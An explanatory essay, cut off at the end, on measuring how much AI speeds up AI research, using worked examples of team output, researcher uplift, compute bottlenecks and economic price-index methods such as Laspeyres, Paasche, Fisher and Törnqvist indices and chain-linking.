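# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research when the work itself keeps changing

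## What is being measured when AI speeds up AI research

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems. Since 2025, researchers at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have passed a growing share of this work to AI. Companies, outside evaluators and forecasters now want to know how much faster research goes as a result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats a doubling of its pace of progress as a danger threshold. The 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning line.

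Research of this kind starts with an idea, for instance that more mathematics in the training data will make a model reason better. Someone has to decide whether the idea is worth testing, write the code and collect the data, run the experiment on specialised chips, watch it for faults, and interpret the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Every stage takes people's time and judgement. Running experiments also takes computing power ("compute"), often a lot of it.

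AI helps unevenly across these stages, and most with code, which AI agents (models that carry out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision) can now write and test themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day to its shared code base as in 2024, though the company warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. There is less evidence on how much AI helps with ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts at it. They found little data on whether AI can rescue a large training run that has started to go wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic described the gains as being in "engineering execution rather than research judgment",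 as quoted by METR researcher Kwa (2026).

### From one task to the pace of progress

People describe how much AI speeds up AI research with a single figure, such as "2x" or "4x", but they mean at least four different things by it. The example of a hypothetical team shows how much these can differ.

Ten researchers at an AI company work a combined 400 hours a week. Before they had AI, they spent half of that time coding experiments, 20 a week at ten hours each. They spent the other half on 20 reports, also at ten hours each. "Report" here loosely covers working out what the results meant, writing them up, and choosing what to try next. Once the team has AI agents, coding an experiment takes 2.5 hours, including the time spent checking the agent's work, while a report still takes ten.

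The **speedup on one task** is 4x for coding and none for reports. This is the easiest of the four quantities to measure because the task stays the same while the tools change. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster, and randomly assigned each of them an older or a newer Claude model. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that those with the older model reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup. This figure compares two models rather than work with and without AI, and it applies to only one script.

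**Researcher uplift** is the gain in a researcher's total effective output across the whole job. Ryan Greenblatt gives a good test for it, which he calls "serial labor acceleration", in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Suppose a company could either keep AI or give it up and have all its staff work X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would find the two options equally good.

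For the example team, the answer depends on how much extra experiments are worth when reports still take as long as before. If an experiment were useless without its own report, the team would do 32 of each per week, and the uplift would be 1.6x. Kwa starts from a milder assumption, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. Under it, people keep dividing their time as before, and the uplift equals the task speedup raised to the power of that task's share of the working week. Coding took half the week, so the uplift is 4^0.5, or 2x, with the team coding 80 experiments and writing 20 reports per week.

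This measure is easy to confuse with growth in the number of researchers or with the share of work AI does. Greenblatt thinks doubling the number of researchers helps much less than having the same researchers work twice as fast. A company where AI does 90% of the work has an uplift far below 10x.

**R&D speedup** is a property of the whole laboratory, which needs compute as well as researchers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the two as useful only together, because researchers need chips to learn which ideas are good, and the chips sit idle unless someone has thought of a test to run. The example team now has 80 experiments a week to run on the chips that used to serve 20, so each experiment must either make do with about a quarter of the compute or wait.

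Greenblatt's rough conversion, which both Kwa and Tadepalli use, is:

R&D speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

"Labour speedup" here is researcher uplift, and "compute growth" is the factor by which the compute available for experiments has risen. The exponents sum to one because Greenblatt reasons that making both the staff and the experiment compute X times faster would make research X times faster. With compute unchanged, the second factor is 1, so the team's 2x uplift yields an R&D speedup of 2^0.55, or about 1.5x. A laboratory needs a researcher uplift of about 3.5x to get a 2x R&D speedup from labour alone.

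The exponents are a judgement, since nobody has measured them for AI research. Greenblatt also calls 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. Doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of 2.7x if labour's exponent is 0.7, and 10x if it is 0.3. The shape of the formula is also open to doubt, because it lets faster researchers make up for missing compute without limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch as knowing of "no good estimate" of how strongly labour and compute depend on each other. Epoch points instead to American manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (how readily one can replace the other) is 0.7. Greenblatt's formula implies an elasticity of 1. In a model with the same weights but an elasticity of 0.7, the R&D speedup can never pass about 6.4x, however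 fast the researchers become. The two models nearly agree for small uplifts, and Greenblatt defends the simple formula only for increases below about 30x.

**Acceleration** is today's pace of capability progress divided by an earlier pace, whatever the cause. Part of that progress needs no research, because companies also improve their models by training them with more compute. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to larger training runs and two thirds to better algorithms. If everyone in the laboratory were like the example team, and training runs kept growing as before, models would improve at 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3, or about 1.3 times the old pace, so a 4x speedup at coding would produce a 1.3x acceleration. On the same assumptions, a researcher uplift of 3.5x would double the pace of research, but doubling the pace of capability progress would take about 5.3x. Other estimates of the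 uplift needed for that doubling are higher. As Greenblatt understands it, the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8x. Anthropic has written that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be 40x based on the company's own figure of 4x.

Acceleration can also come from things other than AI's help. By Kwa's account, compute is tripling every year, and 3^0.45 is about 1.6, so research input would grow by that factor annually even if AI gave researchers no help. Greenblatt's formula leaves out an effect in the other direction. If researchers pick the easy ideas first, a laboratory needs more and more effort just to hold its pace. People can therefore agree about the pace and still disagree about the cause. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn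 of 2026 and found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively due to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more compute, and that AI's share falls below half when this compute is counted separately.

People misread published figures when they confuse these four quantities. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about 4x as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. In April the company described its acceleration as "well short of" a doubling. Both statements can be true. Greenblatt calculated that if researcher uplift were really 4x, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. He found that hard to believe and guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was nearer 1.55x.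 The staff may have had something narrower in mind. Someone on the example team who was thinking about code could honestly say "4x" even though the laboratory's models were improving only 1.3 times as fast.

### A changing list of work

The arithmetic so far has relied on the team doing only two kinds of work, but real teams' work changes. A year after the agents arrive, this team still writes reports and codes experiments, but the experiments are small and number in the hundreds each month. It also builds dashboards, which are web pages that show how each experiment is going. How much faster the team works than before depends on which work is compared. The team's old week included no dashboards, and nobody would now choose to spend a week the old way.

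Economists face a similar difficulty when they measure the cost of living, because households buy different things from one decade to the next. Their usual tool is a **price index**, a single number for the change in many prices between two dates. To compute one, a statistician fixes a **basket**, a list of goods with a quantity for each, and divides the basket's cost at the later date by its cost at the earlier date.

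The same tool works for research if we treat the hours a task takes as its price. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) formalizes this. A person has a budget of T working hours and chooses how many of each task to do, x₁, x₂ and so on, to produce the most value. Each task takes a certain number of hours, t₁, t₂ and so on, and the total, t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + …, can't exceed T. AI lowers some of these prices. For the example team, an experiment now takes 2.5 hours instead of ten, while a report takes as long as before, and the team has responded by running more experiments.

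The measured speedup depends on the choice of basket. The old week of 20 experiments and 20 reports took 400 hours before AI and takes 250 with it. The price index is 250/400, or 0.625, and its inverse is a speedup of 1.6x. The week the team chose once it had agents, with 80 experiments and 20 reports, takes 400 hours with AI and would have taken 1,000 without it, so the speedup is 2.5x. Both calculations are correct. The 2x uplift lies between the two results, as it should under some simplifying assumptions about how the team chooses its work.

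So far, only the mix of known tasks has changed. The team ran experiments and wrote reports before AI and still does, in different proportions, so someone could look up how long each used to take. Dashboards are harder, because the team never built one by hand and has no such record. Suppose the team now gives up four experiments a week to build four dashboards, at 2.5 hours each. To compute a speedup for this new week, someone must guess how long a dashboard would have taken without AI. A guess of 50 hours gives 2.9x and a guess of 200 hours gives 4.4x, even though the team does the same work with the same tools in both cases. Even a perfect guess would mislead, since the team could have built dashboards by hand all along and evidently didn't think them worth the time. Kwa lists real examples from METR, including a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other and a web page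 for following long-running agents. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked about gains in speed and gains in value separately, partly because extra tasks like these can inflate the figure for speed.

Some new tasks exist only because of AI, so even in principle there is no answer to how long they would take without it. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that people may shift towards verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, and without the agents there would be nothing to verify. It makes more sense to count this checking as part of the time an experiment takes, as in the team's figure of 2.5 hours, but a researcher keeping a diary of the week might well record it as a separate task.

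A task can also change while keeping its name. The team's 80 small experiments are not four times as much work as its old 20, although both are called experiments. If a small experiment would have taken four hours by hand instead of ten, the speedup on the new week of experiments and reports drops from 2.5x to 1.3x. Economists have no standard way of dividing work into tasks (METR, 2026), so the tasks on a list may change even when the list looks the same.

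The parallel with prices is imperfect. A statistician can look up a price at both dates, but the hours a task takes vary between researchers, and few teams record them. However, an experimenter can recreate the old hours by taking the AI away, at least for tasks that people are still willing to do by hand, while a price statistician cannot make today's shoppers pay 2021 prices.

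## Three ways to count the same time saving

The example team came out 1.6 times as fast on its old week's work and 2.5 times as fast on the week it chose once it had agents. In a note of May 2026, *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR named these two results and the quantity that lies between them. "Old tasks" are what a person would do on a typical day without AI, for instance an average workday in 2021. "New tasks" are what the same person does on a typical day once AI is available, whether or not AI helps with each of them. The three measures are:

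- **Old-task uplift**: the hours the old tasks take without AI, divided by the hours they take with it.
- **New-task uplift**: the same division for the new tasks.
- **Value uplift**: the worth of what the person produces with AI, divided by the worth of what they produce without it, when they may choose a different mix of tasks in each case.

Under some simplifying assumptions, they always fall in this order:

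old-task uplift ≤ value uplift ≤ new-task uplift

An employer would normally want to know the value uplift, but measuring it directly requires a way to compare the worth of different kinds of output. The other two measures can be calculated from hours alone, so if the order holds, they can be used to put limits on the value uplift.

In METR's first example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that take an hour each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work took eight hours and now takes six, so the old-task uplift is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the new-task uplift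 is 12/8, or +50%.

For the value uplift, METR supposes that a day's value is √(documents × pull requests). Under this formula, a day with no documents is worth nothing, and doubling both documents and pull requests doubles the day's value. The engineer divides the hours evenly because that makes the product as large as possible. The day's value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

In the second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. With AI, the engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request per day to four of each. The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speedup of 67%. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 24 without AI, a speedup of 200%. The day's value rises from √3.2 to √16, a gain of 124%. The same change could therefore be reported as AI tripling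 the engineer's speed or as AI raising it by two thirds.

### Why the order holds

Value uplift can't be smaller than old-task uplift, because the engineer could always do more of the old mix. In the first example, the old day's work takes six hours with AI. Filling the other two hours with the same mix would bring the day's total to 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, worth 5.33, or 33% more than before. The engineer instead chose four documents and eight pull requests, which someone who chooses well would do only if it was worth at least as much.

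The upper limit comes from taking the AI away. The new day's work would then take 12 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do two thirds of it, or 2⅔ documents and 5⅓ pull requests. Losing AI therefore can't cut the engineer's output by more than a factor of 1.5. Those two thirds are worth 3.77, slightly less than the old day's 4.

The general proof has the same two steps. Let t list the hours each task takes without AI, and t′ the hours with it. Let x be the old mix of tasks and x′ the new one, and let t·x be the total hours, t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + …. Both t·x and t′·x′ equal the length of the working day, T. Let u(x) be the worth of a mix, and assume that scaling every quantity by a factor scales the worth by the same factor.

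1. Call the old-task uplift A, so A = t·x / t′·x = T / t′·x. With AI, the scaled-up mix Ax takes exactly T hours, and it is worth A × u(x). The person chose x′ when Ax was possible, so u(x′) ≥ A × u(x), and the value uplift u(x′)/u(x) is at least A.
2. Call the new-task uplift B, so B = t·x′ / t′·x′ = t·x′ / T. Without AI, the scaled-down mix x′/B takes exactly T hours, and it is worth u(x′)/B. The person chose x when x′/B was possible, so u(x) ≥ u(x′)/B, and the value uplift is at most B.

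This argument dates to 1924, when A. A. Konüs, an economist at a Moscow institute that studied business cycles, asked how to measure the cost of living itself and not only the cost of a list of goods. His index is the least a household must spend at today's prices to reach a given standard of living, divided by the least it would have had to spend at the old prices. Statisticians can't observe this index directly, but they can calculate the **Laspeyres index**, which prices the earlier period's basket at both dates, and the **Paasche index**, which prices the later period's basket at both dates. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) gives Konüs's reasoning. The old basket is one way to reach the old standard of living, so at today's prices the cheapest way can't cost more than that basket. The Laspeyres index can therefore be too high but not too low. By the same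 reasoning, the Paasche index can be too low but not too high.

Measured in hours, the engineer's Laspeyres index is 6/8, the inverse of the 1.33x uplift on the old tasks. The Paasche index is 8/12, the inverse of the 1.5x uplift on the new tasks.

Cunningham and Whitfill show the same ordering as areas under a demand curve, which relates the number of pull requests the engineer writes to the time each one takes. AI saves half an hour per pull request, which adds up to two hours on the four that the engineer used to write, or four hours on all eight. But the extra four were not worth an hour each, or the engineer would have written them before, so the gain from each is less than half an hour. If the engineer always spends four hours a day on pull requests, the area under the curve is 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8 hours. Their measure of worth is slightly different here because they count the gain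 in hours, not as a ratio.

### How readily people switch tasks

How far apart the limits lie, and where between them the truth falls, depends on how willingly people move from one kind of work to another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for the case where AI speeds up one part of the work by a single factor. Let s be the share of working time that this part took before AI, β the factor by which AI speeds it up, and ε the elasticity of substitution between this part and the rest. If people divide their time as well as they can, output rises by the factor:

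value uplift = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

At ε = 0, the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/β). This is Amdahl's law in computer science, where the part of a program that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole program can run. It is also the formula for old-task uplift, because someone who never changes their mix of work gains only the time AI saves on that mix. As ε approaches 1, the formula becomes β^s, the Cobb-Douglas rule that gave the example team its 2x. As ε grows without limit, the two kinds of work become interchangeable and the result approaches β, because people do only the work that AI speeds up.

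For small speedups the elasticity hardly matters. When AI makes half of the work 1.1 times as fast, Cunningham finds a gain of between 4.8% and 5.0% for every elasticity from 0 to 2. For large speedups it matters a great deal, and so does the date at which someone measured the time share. These are his results when AI makes a tenth of the work five times as fast:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tenth is the share before AI | Gain if the tenth is the share after AI |
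|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| ½ | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| No limit (interchangeable) | 400% | Cannot occur |

The second column runs in the opposite direction because the share of time spent on each task changes. If the two kinds of work need each other, people spend a smaller share of their time on the part that AI has sped up. A task that fills a tenth of the week now must have filled about 36% of it before, so a fivefold speedup is a large gain. If the elasticity is 2, people shift their time toward the faster work, and a task that fills a tenth of the week now filled only about 2% before. The last entry is missing because someone who treated the tasks as interchangeable would now spend all their time on the faster one, not a tenth of it.

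This matters in practice because a company that starts keeping records today only gets time shares from after AI arrived. A company that also has shares from before AI can do better by using the change to calculate the elasticity, ε. AI multiplies the ratio of time spent on the faster work to time spent on everything else by β^(ε−1). Suppose a team spent half of its week coding before AI and now spends two thirds of it coding, with coding four times as fast. The ratio has gone from 1 to 2, so 4^(ε−1) = 2 and ε is 1.5. The value uplift is then 2.25x, between the limits of 1.6x and 3x.

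Researchers disagree about which elasticity to expect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 as its central value and reports that models of AI-driven growth generally use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on economy-wide estimates of how easily labour and capital replace each other. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up substitutes. He describes doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but much of it is fact-checking, literature reviews and charts that he wouldn't otherwise have spent the time on. For the example team, whose coding became four times as fast, an elasticity of 0.61 gives a value uplift of 1.8x and an elasticity of 2 gives 2.5x.

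Both views may be right about different things. Coding and thinking as a whole are hard to substitute for each other, but one chart is easy to replace with another chart or a table. An elasticity that economists estimated for broad categories is therefore weak evidence about individual chatbot requests.

A single elasticity may also be the wrong description when a price collapses. Cunningham imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spent almost nothing on gold before, so the gain measured by their old spending is negligible. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold objects, valuing those objects at the old price suggests that their income has nearly doubled. People would use gold in place of steel only once gold was very cheap, so their response to small price changes today couldn't have predicted that use. The same problem arises with tasks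 that people do only because AI made them quick.

### One figure from two limits

Price statisticians who want a single number take the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, which is the square root of their product. They don't use an ordinary average because its result depends on which period is the starting point. The ordinary average of the example team's limits, 1.6x and 2.5x, is 2.05x. If we instead compare the week without AI to the week with it, the limits become 1/1.6 and 1/2.5, or 0.625 and 0.4, which average 0.5125. That would mean the team was 1.95 times as fast with AI, not 2.05. The geometric mean gives 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, so the two agree.

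Statisticians call this requirement the time reversal test. According to Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, it goes back to the Dutch economist Pierson, who was so upset in 1896 to find common formulas failing it that he proposed giving up index numbers altogether. The geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices is the **Fisher index**, after the economist Irving Fisher. Diewert and Shimizu list 21 properties that one might reasonably want from a price index, and it is the only formula that has them all. In terms of uplift:

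Fisher uplift = √(old-task uplift × new-task uplift)

In both of METR's examples, this gives exactly the right answer. The square root of 1.33 × 1.5 is 1.41, and the square root of 1.67 × 3 is 2.24. It works because the engineer splits the time evenly between the two tasks, both before and after AI. The old-task uplift is then 2β/(1 + β) and the new-task uplift is (1 + β)/2, so their product is β. The value uplift is the square root of β, because the Cobb-Douglas formula with half of the time on each task gives β^0.5. Diewert proves more generally that the Fisher index is exact whenever worth is the square root of a sum of products of pairs of quantities, and √(documents × pull requests) is the simplest case.

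Real work may not have this form. Suppose the division of time is Cobb-Douglas, but AI speeds up only the tasks that take a tenth of the time, making them five times faster. The old-task uplift is 1/(0.9 + 0.02), or 1.087x, and the new-task uplift is 0.9 + 0.5, or 1.4x. Their geometric mean gives an estimate of about 1.23x, but the true uplift is 5^0.1, or about 1.17x.

The **Törnqvist index** gets this case right. It averages the two periods' shares and not the two results. For prices, with s and s′ as a good's share of spending at the two dates and p and p′ as its price, the formula is:

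ln(Törnqvist index) = the sum over all goods of ½(s + s′) × ln(p′/p)

Suppose AI speeds up one part of the work by a factor of β, and that part takes a share s of working time before AI and s′ after. Using the average of the two shares gives an uplift of β^((s + s′)/2). With Cobb-Douglas production, the two shares are equal, so the uplift is exactly β^s for any value of s.

Neither formula is accurate in every case. If AI again makes a tenth of the work five times as fast but the elasticity is 2, the true gain is 40%, while the Törnqvist formula gives 44% and the Fisher formula 62%. If tasks are done in fixed proportions, the Fisher formula is exact and the Törnqvist formula slightly overstates the gain.

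These differences rarely matter for consumer prices. Both formulas are what Diewert calls superlative, meaning that each is exact for some description of preferences flexible enough to approximate any other for small changes. They agree closely when prices and quantities change little between the two dates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses such an index for one version of its consumer price index, because weights from both periods capture how shoppers switch between goods. But Diewert warns that the formulas may stop being exact when prices swing widely. The hours needed for some coding tasks have fallen by four fifths in a year or two, and few consumer prices fall that fast.

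### Where the order can fail

Everything so far assumes that people know how much AI actually helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR acknowledges in its note that people divide their time according to *perceived* uplift. People clearly act on their expectations. When METR (2026) ran an experiment that would have made developers do some tasks without AI, 30% to 50% of them said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do that way.

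These expectations may be inaccurate. In an earlier METR trial, 16 developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. A larger study, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found that people also overestimated the saving on much simpler work. It used tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. The predictions implied that AI would save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. Most of the error came from the time with AI, which people predicted would be 43.3 seconds but was 86.2, while their prediction of 99 seconds without AI was close to the actual 93.7.

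On the easier tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower, yet they used it 38% of the time when given the choice. Practice didn't help, since people first assigned to use AI later chose it more often and misjudged its speed by more. These magnitudes aren't a reliable guide to research, because much of the lost time went on typing or pasting the request, which takes a trivial share of a job that lasts days. But the study shows that people can keep choosing a slower method while believing it to be faster.

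Mistakes like these can reverse METR's inequalities, so that the two measures based on hours no longer put any limit on the value uplift. Suppose that pull requests and documents each took an hour before AI, and that the elasticity between them is 2. AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes that pull requests have become four times as fast and documents no faster. With correct beliefs, the old-task, value and new-task uplifts would be +33%, +50% and +67%. With these mistaken beliefs, the engineer moves from four hours a day on pull requests to 6.4, and finishes 6.4 pull requests and 3.2 documents. That work would have taken 9.6 hours without AI, so the new-task uplift is only +20%. The value uplift is +17%, and the old-task uplift is still +33%.

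People may also have good reasons not to maximise today's output, such as learning and exploration, which METR mentions. An engineer who spends an afternoon testing whether an agent can handle a new kind of job may lose time that day and gain it back later. An employer and an engineer can also value different things, and METR notes that it is hard to design incentives that make people maximise their real productivity.

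The assumption that work comes in well-defined tasks causes more trouble in practice. Suppose the engineer spends half of the day on "coding", of which a tenth is plotting scripts and the rest is delicate changes to core software. AI makes the scripts five times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The true old-task uplift is 1/(0.95 + 0.01), or about 4%. A researcher who sees only the requests that reach the AI, all of them for scripts, and applies the fivefold speedup to all coding would report 67%, which is far too high for a figure that is supposed to be a lower limit.

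METR suspects an error of this kind in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, which applies the speedup on observed requests to whole categories of work. The paper acknowledges that tasks within a category differ, since nine of a developer's ten pull requests in a day might be minor documentation updates and the tenth a critical infrastructure change. Kwa finds a smaller effect when starting from the amount of code that staff produce. If coding took half their time and they now produce eight times as much code, a Cobb-Douglas calculation gives an uplift of 2.83x, but this falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code.

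It is also unclear where a task ends. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures the time from receiving a task to handing over the result, then counts the extra defects that get through when AI helps. The net saving is the time saved per task minus the extra defects per task multiplied by the minutes someone later spends on each. If AI saves 30 minutes on an hour's task but lets through one more defect in every ten tasks, the saving disappears once the average defect takes 300 minutes to deal with. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that faster work at one desk can create rework at another, so adding up the average saving at each desk overstates the organisation's overall gain.

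The order can fail even when people make no mistakes. The proof assumed that scaling up every task scales up the value in proportion, which implies that people who can do more will increase every task by the same proportion. Economists call such preferences **homothetic**. Diewert calls the assumption restrictive for households, because as people grow richer they spend a smaller share on some goods and a larger share on others. Time use shows a mild version of this. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) estimates that when people spend 10% more time browsing the web, they spend only about 9.3% more time on its productive uses.

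Suppose the engineer's colleagues can use only four pull requests a day, and any more are worth nothing. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests a day. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer spends the two hours saved on documents, so the new day's work is six documents and four pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours, so the old-task uplift is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work would have taken ten hours without AI, so the new-task uplift is 10/8, or +25%. The order of the two uplifts has reversed, although the engineer chose perfectly both times.

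The value uplift now depends on which day's output is used as the standard. With AI, matching the old day's output takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%, while matching the new day's output takes eight hours instead of ten, a gain of 25%. AI helps less with the larger output because a larger share of it is documents. Konüs proved that, even in this case, there is always some standard between the old and the new for which the true index lies between the two observable ones, whichever of them is larger. Diewert shows that the Törnqvist index can be exact for a standard at the geometric mean of the old and new levels, and this result does not require preferences to be homothetic.

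A laboratory's speedup from AI can therefore differ depending on whether it is measured on last year's research programme or this year's. The difference is likely to be small when the two programmes are similar in scale and content, and can be large when AI has let the laboratory take on a much bigger programme of different work.

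## Linking periods and adjusting for quality in price statistics

In METR's second example, the limits of 1.67x and 3x are far apart because AI sped up pull requests fivefold in a single step. Price statisticians have the same difficulty when they compare distant years. They reduce it by chain-linking, which means comparing each year only with the next and multiplying the results. They use hedonic adjustment to account for changes in the products themselves, such as when a new computer costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast.

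### Why the United States gave up its base year

A country's real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what it produces, adjusted for price changes. Until the mid-1990s, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) made this adjustment by valuing every year's output at the prices of one base year. This method works well as long as relative prices stay roughly the same, so it became less reliable when computer prices collapsed.

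Steindel, in *Chain-weighting*, an article of December 1995, shows why with an economy that makes only potato chips and computers. In 1977 it makes 10,000 bags of chips at $2 each and one computer at $10,000. In 1992 it makes 13,000 bags at $3.50 and eight computers at $1,250. Growth over the 15 years depends heavily on the base year:

| Prices used | Growth in output, 1977–92 |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 253% |
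| 1982 | 142% |
| 1987 | 82% |
| 1992 | 53% |
| Chained in five-year steps | 108% |

The eight computers are valued at $80,000 in 1977 prices and $10,000 in 1992 prices. To get the chained figure, Steindel measures growth over each five-year period twice, once at the prices of its first year and once at the prices of its last, and averages the two. He then multiplies the three averages together.

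Growth in real data also looks faster when output is valued at older prices. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated American growth for 1998 as 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Goods whose prices fall fastest tend to be those whose output grows fastest, so older prices give more weight to the fastest-growing goods.

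Growth at old prices corresponds to new-task uplift, and growth at new prices to old-task uplift. Valuing this year's research at the hours it would have taken in 2021 means using 2021 as a base year.

Steindel also imagines a factory that switches from making widgets to making computers when the two sell for the same price. Nothing important has changed, but GDP at 1987 prices rises because computers cost more than widgets in 1987. The engineer's output can appear to rise in the same way. With AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, so writing one fewer document and one more pull request leaves the amount of work unchanged. But if each task is valued at the hours it took before AI, the swap appears to add four hours of output.

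The BEA used to move its base year forward about every five years. Each move improved the figures for recent years, worsened those for earlier years, and revised the published history. Switching from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered measured annual growth for 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points. *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* (Landefeld and Parker of the BEA, July 1995) announced a chained measure, which replaced the old one at the turn of 1996. For each pair of neighbouring years, the BEA now calculates growth at the earlier year's prices and at the later year's, combines the two with the Fisher formula, and multiplies the yearly results together.

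The switch lowered measured growth. In *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, Landefeld and Grimm (2000) put the reduction at half a percentage point a year for the expansion from 1991 to 1995, and attributed about three fifths of it to falling computer prices. Some critics objected that the BEA was lowering its growth figures just as high technology was speeding up the economy. Steindel replied that a routine move to 1992 prices would also have lowered the figures, and that wanting higher growth rates was a poor reason to keep 1987 prices.

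A drawback of chaining is that the parts no longer add up to the whole. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP is therefore invalid and understates growth in the rest of the economy. American real GDP grew by 3.8% a year between 1996 and 1998, and the subtraction leaves growth of 2.1%, which wrongly suggests that computers were responsible for nearly half of the total. A better approximation weights each part's growth by its average share of current spending in the two years being compared. A laboratory with a chained uplift figure would have to do the same with shares of working time to find how much of the gain came from coding.

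### Chaining the engineer's speedup

If the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one in two steps, each by a factor of √5 (about 2.24), a pull request takes 2.24 hours after the first step. At that point the engineer still divides the day evenly and writes four documents and 1.79 pull requests.

The old day's work, four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, would take 5.79 hours with the halfway tools, so the first link of old-task uplift is 8/5.79, or 1.38x. The halfway day's work would also take 5.79 hours with the final tools, so the second link is also 1.38x, and their product is 1.91x. For new-task uplift, the halfway day's work would have taken 12.94 hours without AI, and the final day's work would have taken 12.94 hours with the halfway tools. Each link is 12.94/8, or 1.62x, and their product is 2.62x.

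| Number of equal steps | Chained old-task uplift | Chained new-task uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67x | 3.00x |
| 2 | 1.91x | 2.62x |
| 4 | 2.06x | 2.42x |
| 10 | 2.16x | 2.31x |

The true value uplift is 2.24x throughout. The chained figures remain valid limits because the value gained over the whole period is the product of the gains at each step, and each gain lies between its own two limits. The figures get closer together with shorter steps because the engineer's mix of work hardly changes during a short step, so the mixes from its start and end give nearly the same result. As the number of steps grows, both figures approach the Divisia index. *Combining Hedonic with Multilateral Indexes for Turnover and Chain Drift* (Kurtzon, 2025) describes the common price formulas as approximations to this index.

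This benefit requires records of the intermediate stages, and people must have adjusted their work at each one. If a model release cuts the time for a pull request overnight from five hours to one, there is no intermediate stage to record, and the limits stay at 1.67x and 3x. Diewert (2021), in *The Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indexes*, recommends chaining when prices and quantities follow smooth trends. If the logarithms of prices and the shares of spending both change linearly over time, a chained Törnqvist index agrees exactly with a direct comparison of the first and last periods.

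Chaining is practical for AI research because trials can compare one model with another, so participants don't have to work without AI. METR's trial with the fine-tuning script did this with two Claude models. A series of such trials, each comparing a new model with its predecessor on tasks typical of the time, would link back to the last model compared with unaided work. But the errors would accumulate. If each trial had an independent error of about 10%, a chain of ten would have an error of about 32%.

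### When the chain drifts

A household normally buys ten units each of detergent and bread, at $1 per unit. For one period detergent is half price and the household buys 30 units of it. Then prices and purchases return to their original levels. A good price index should then return to 1.

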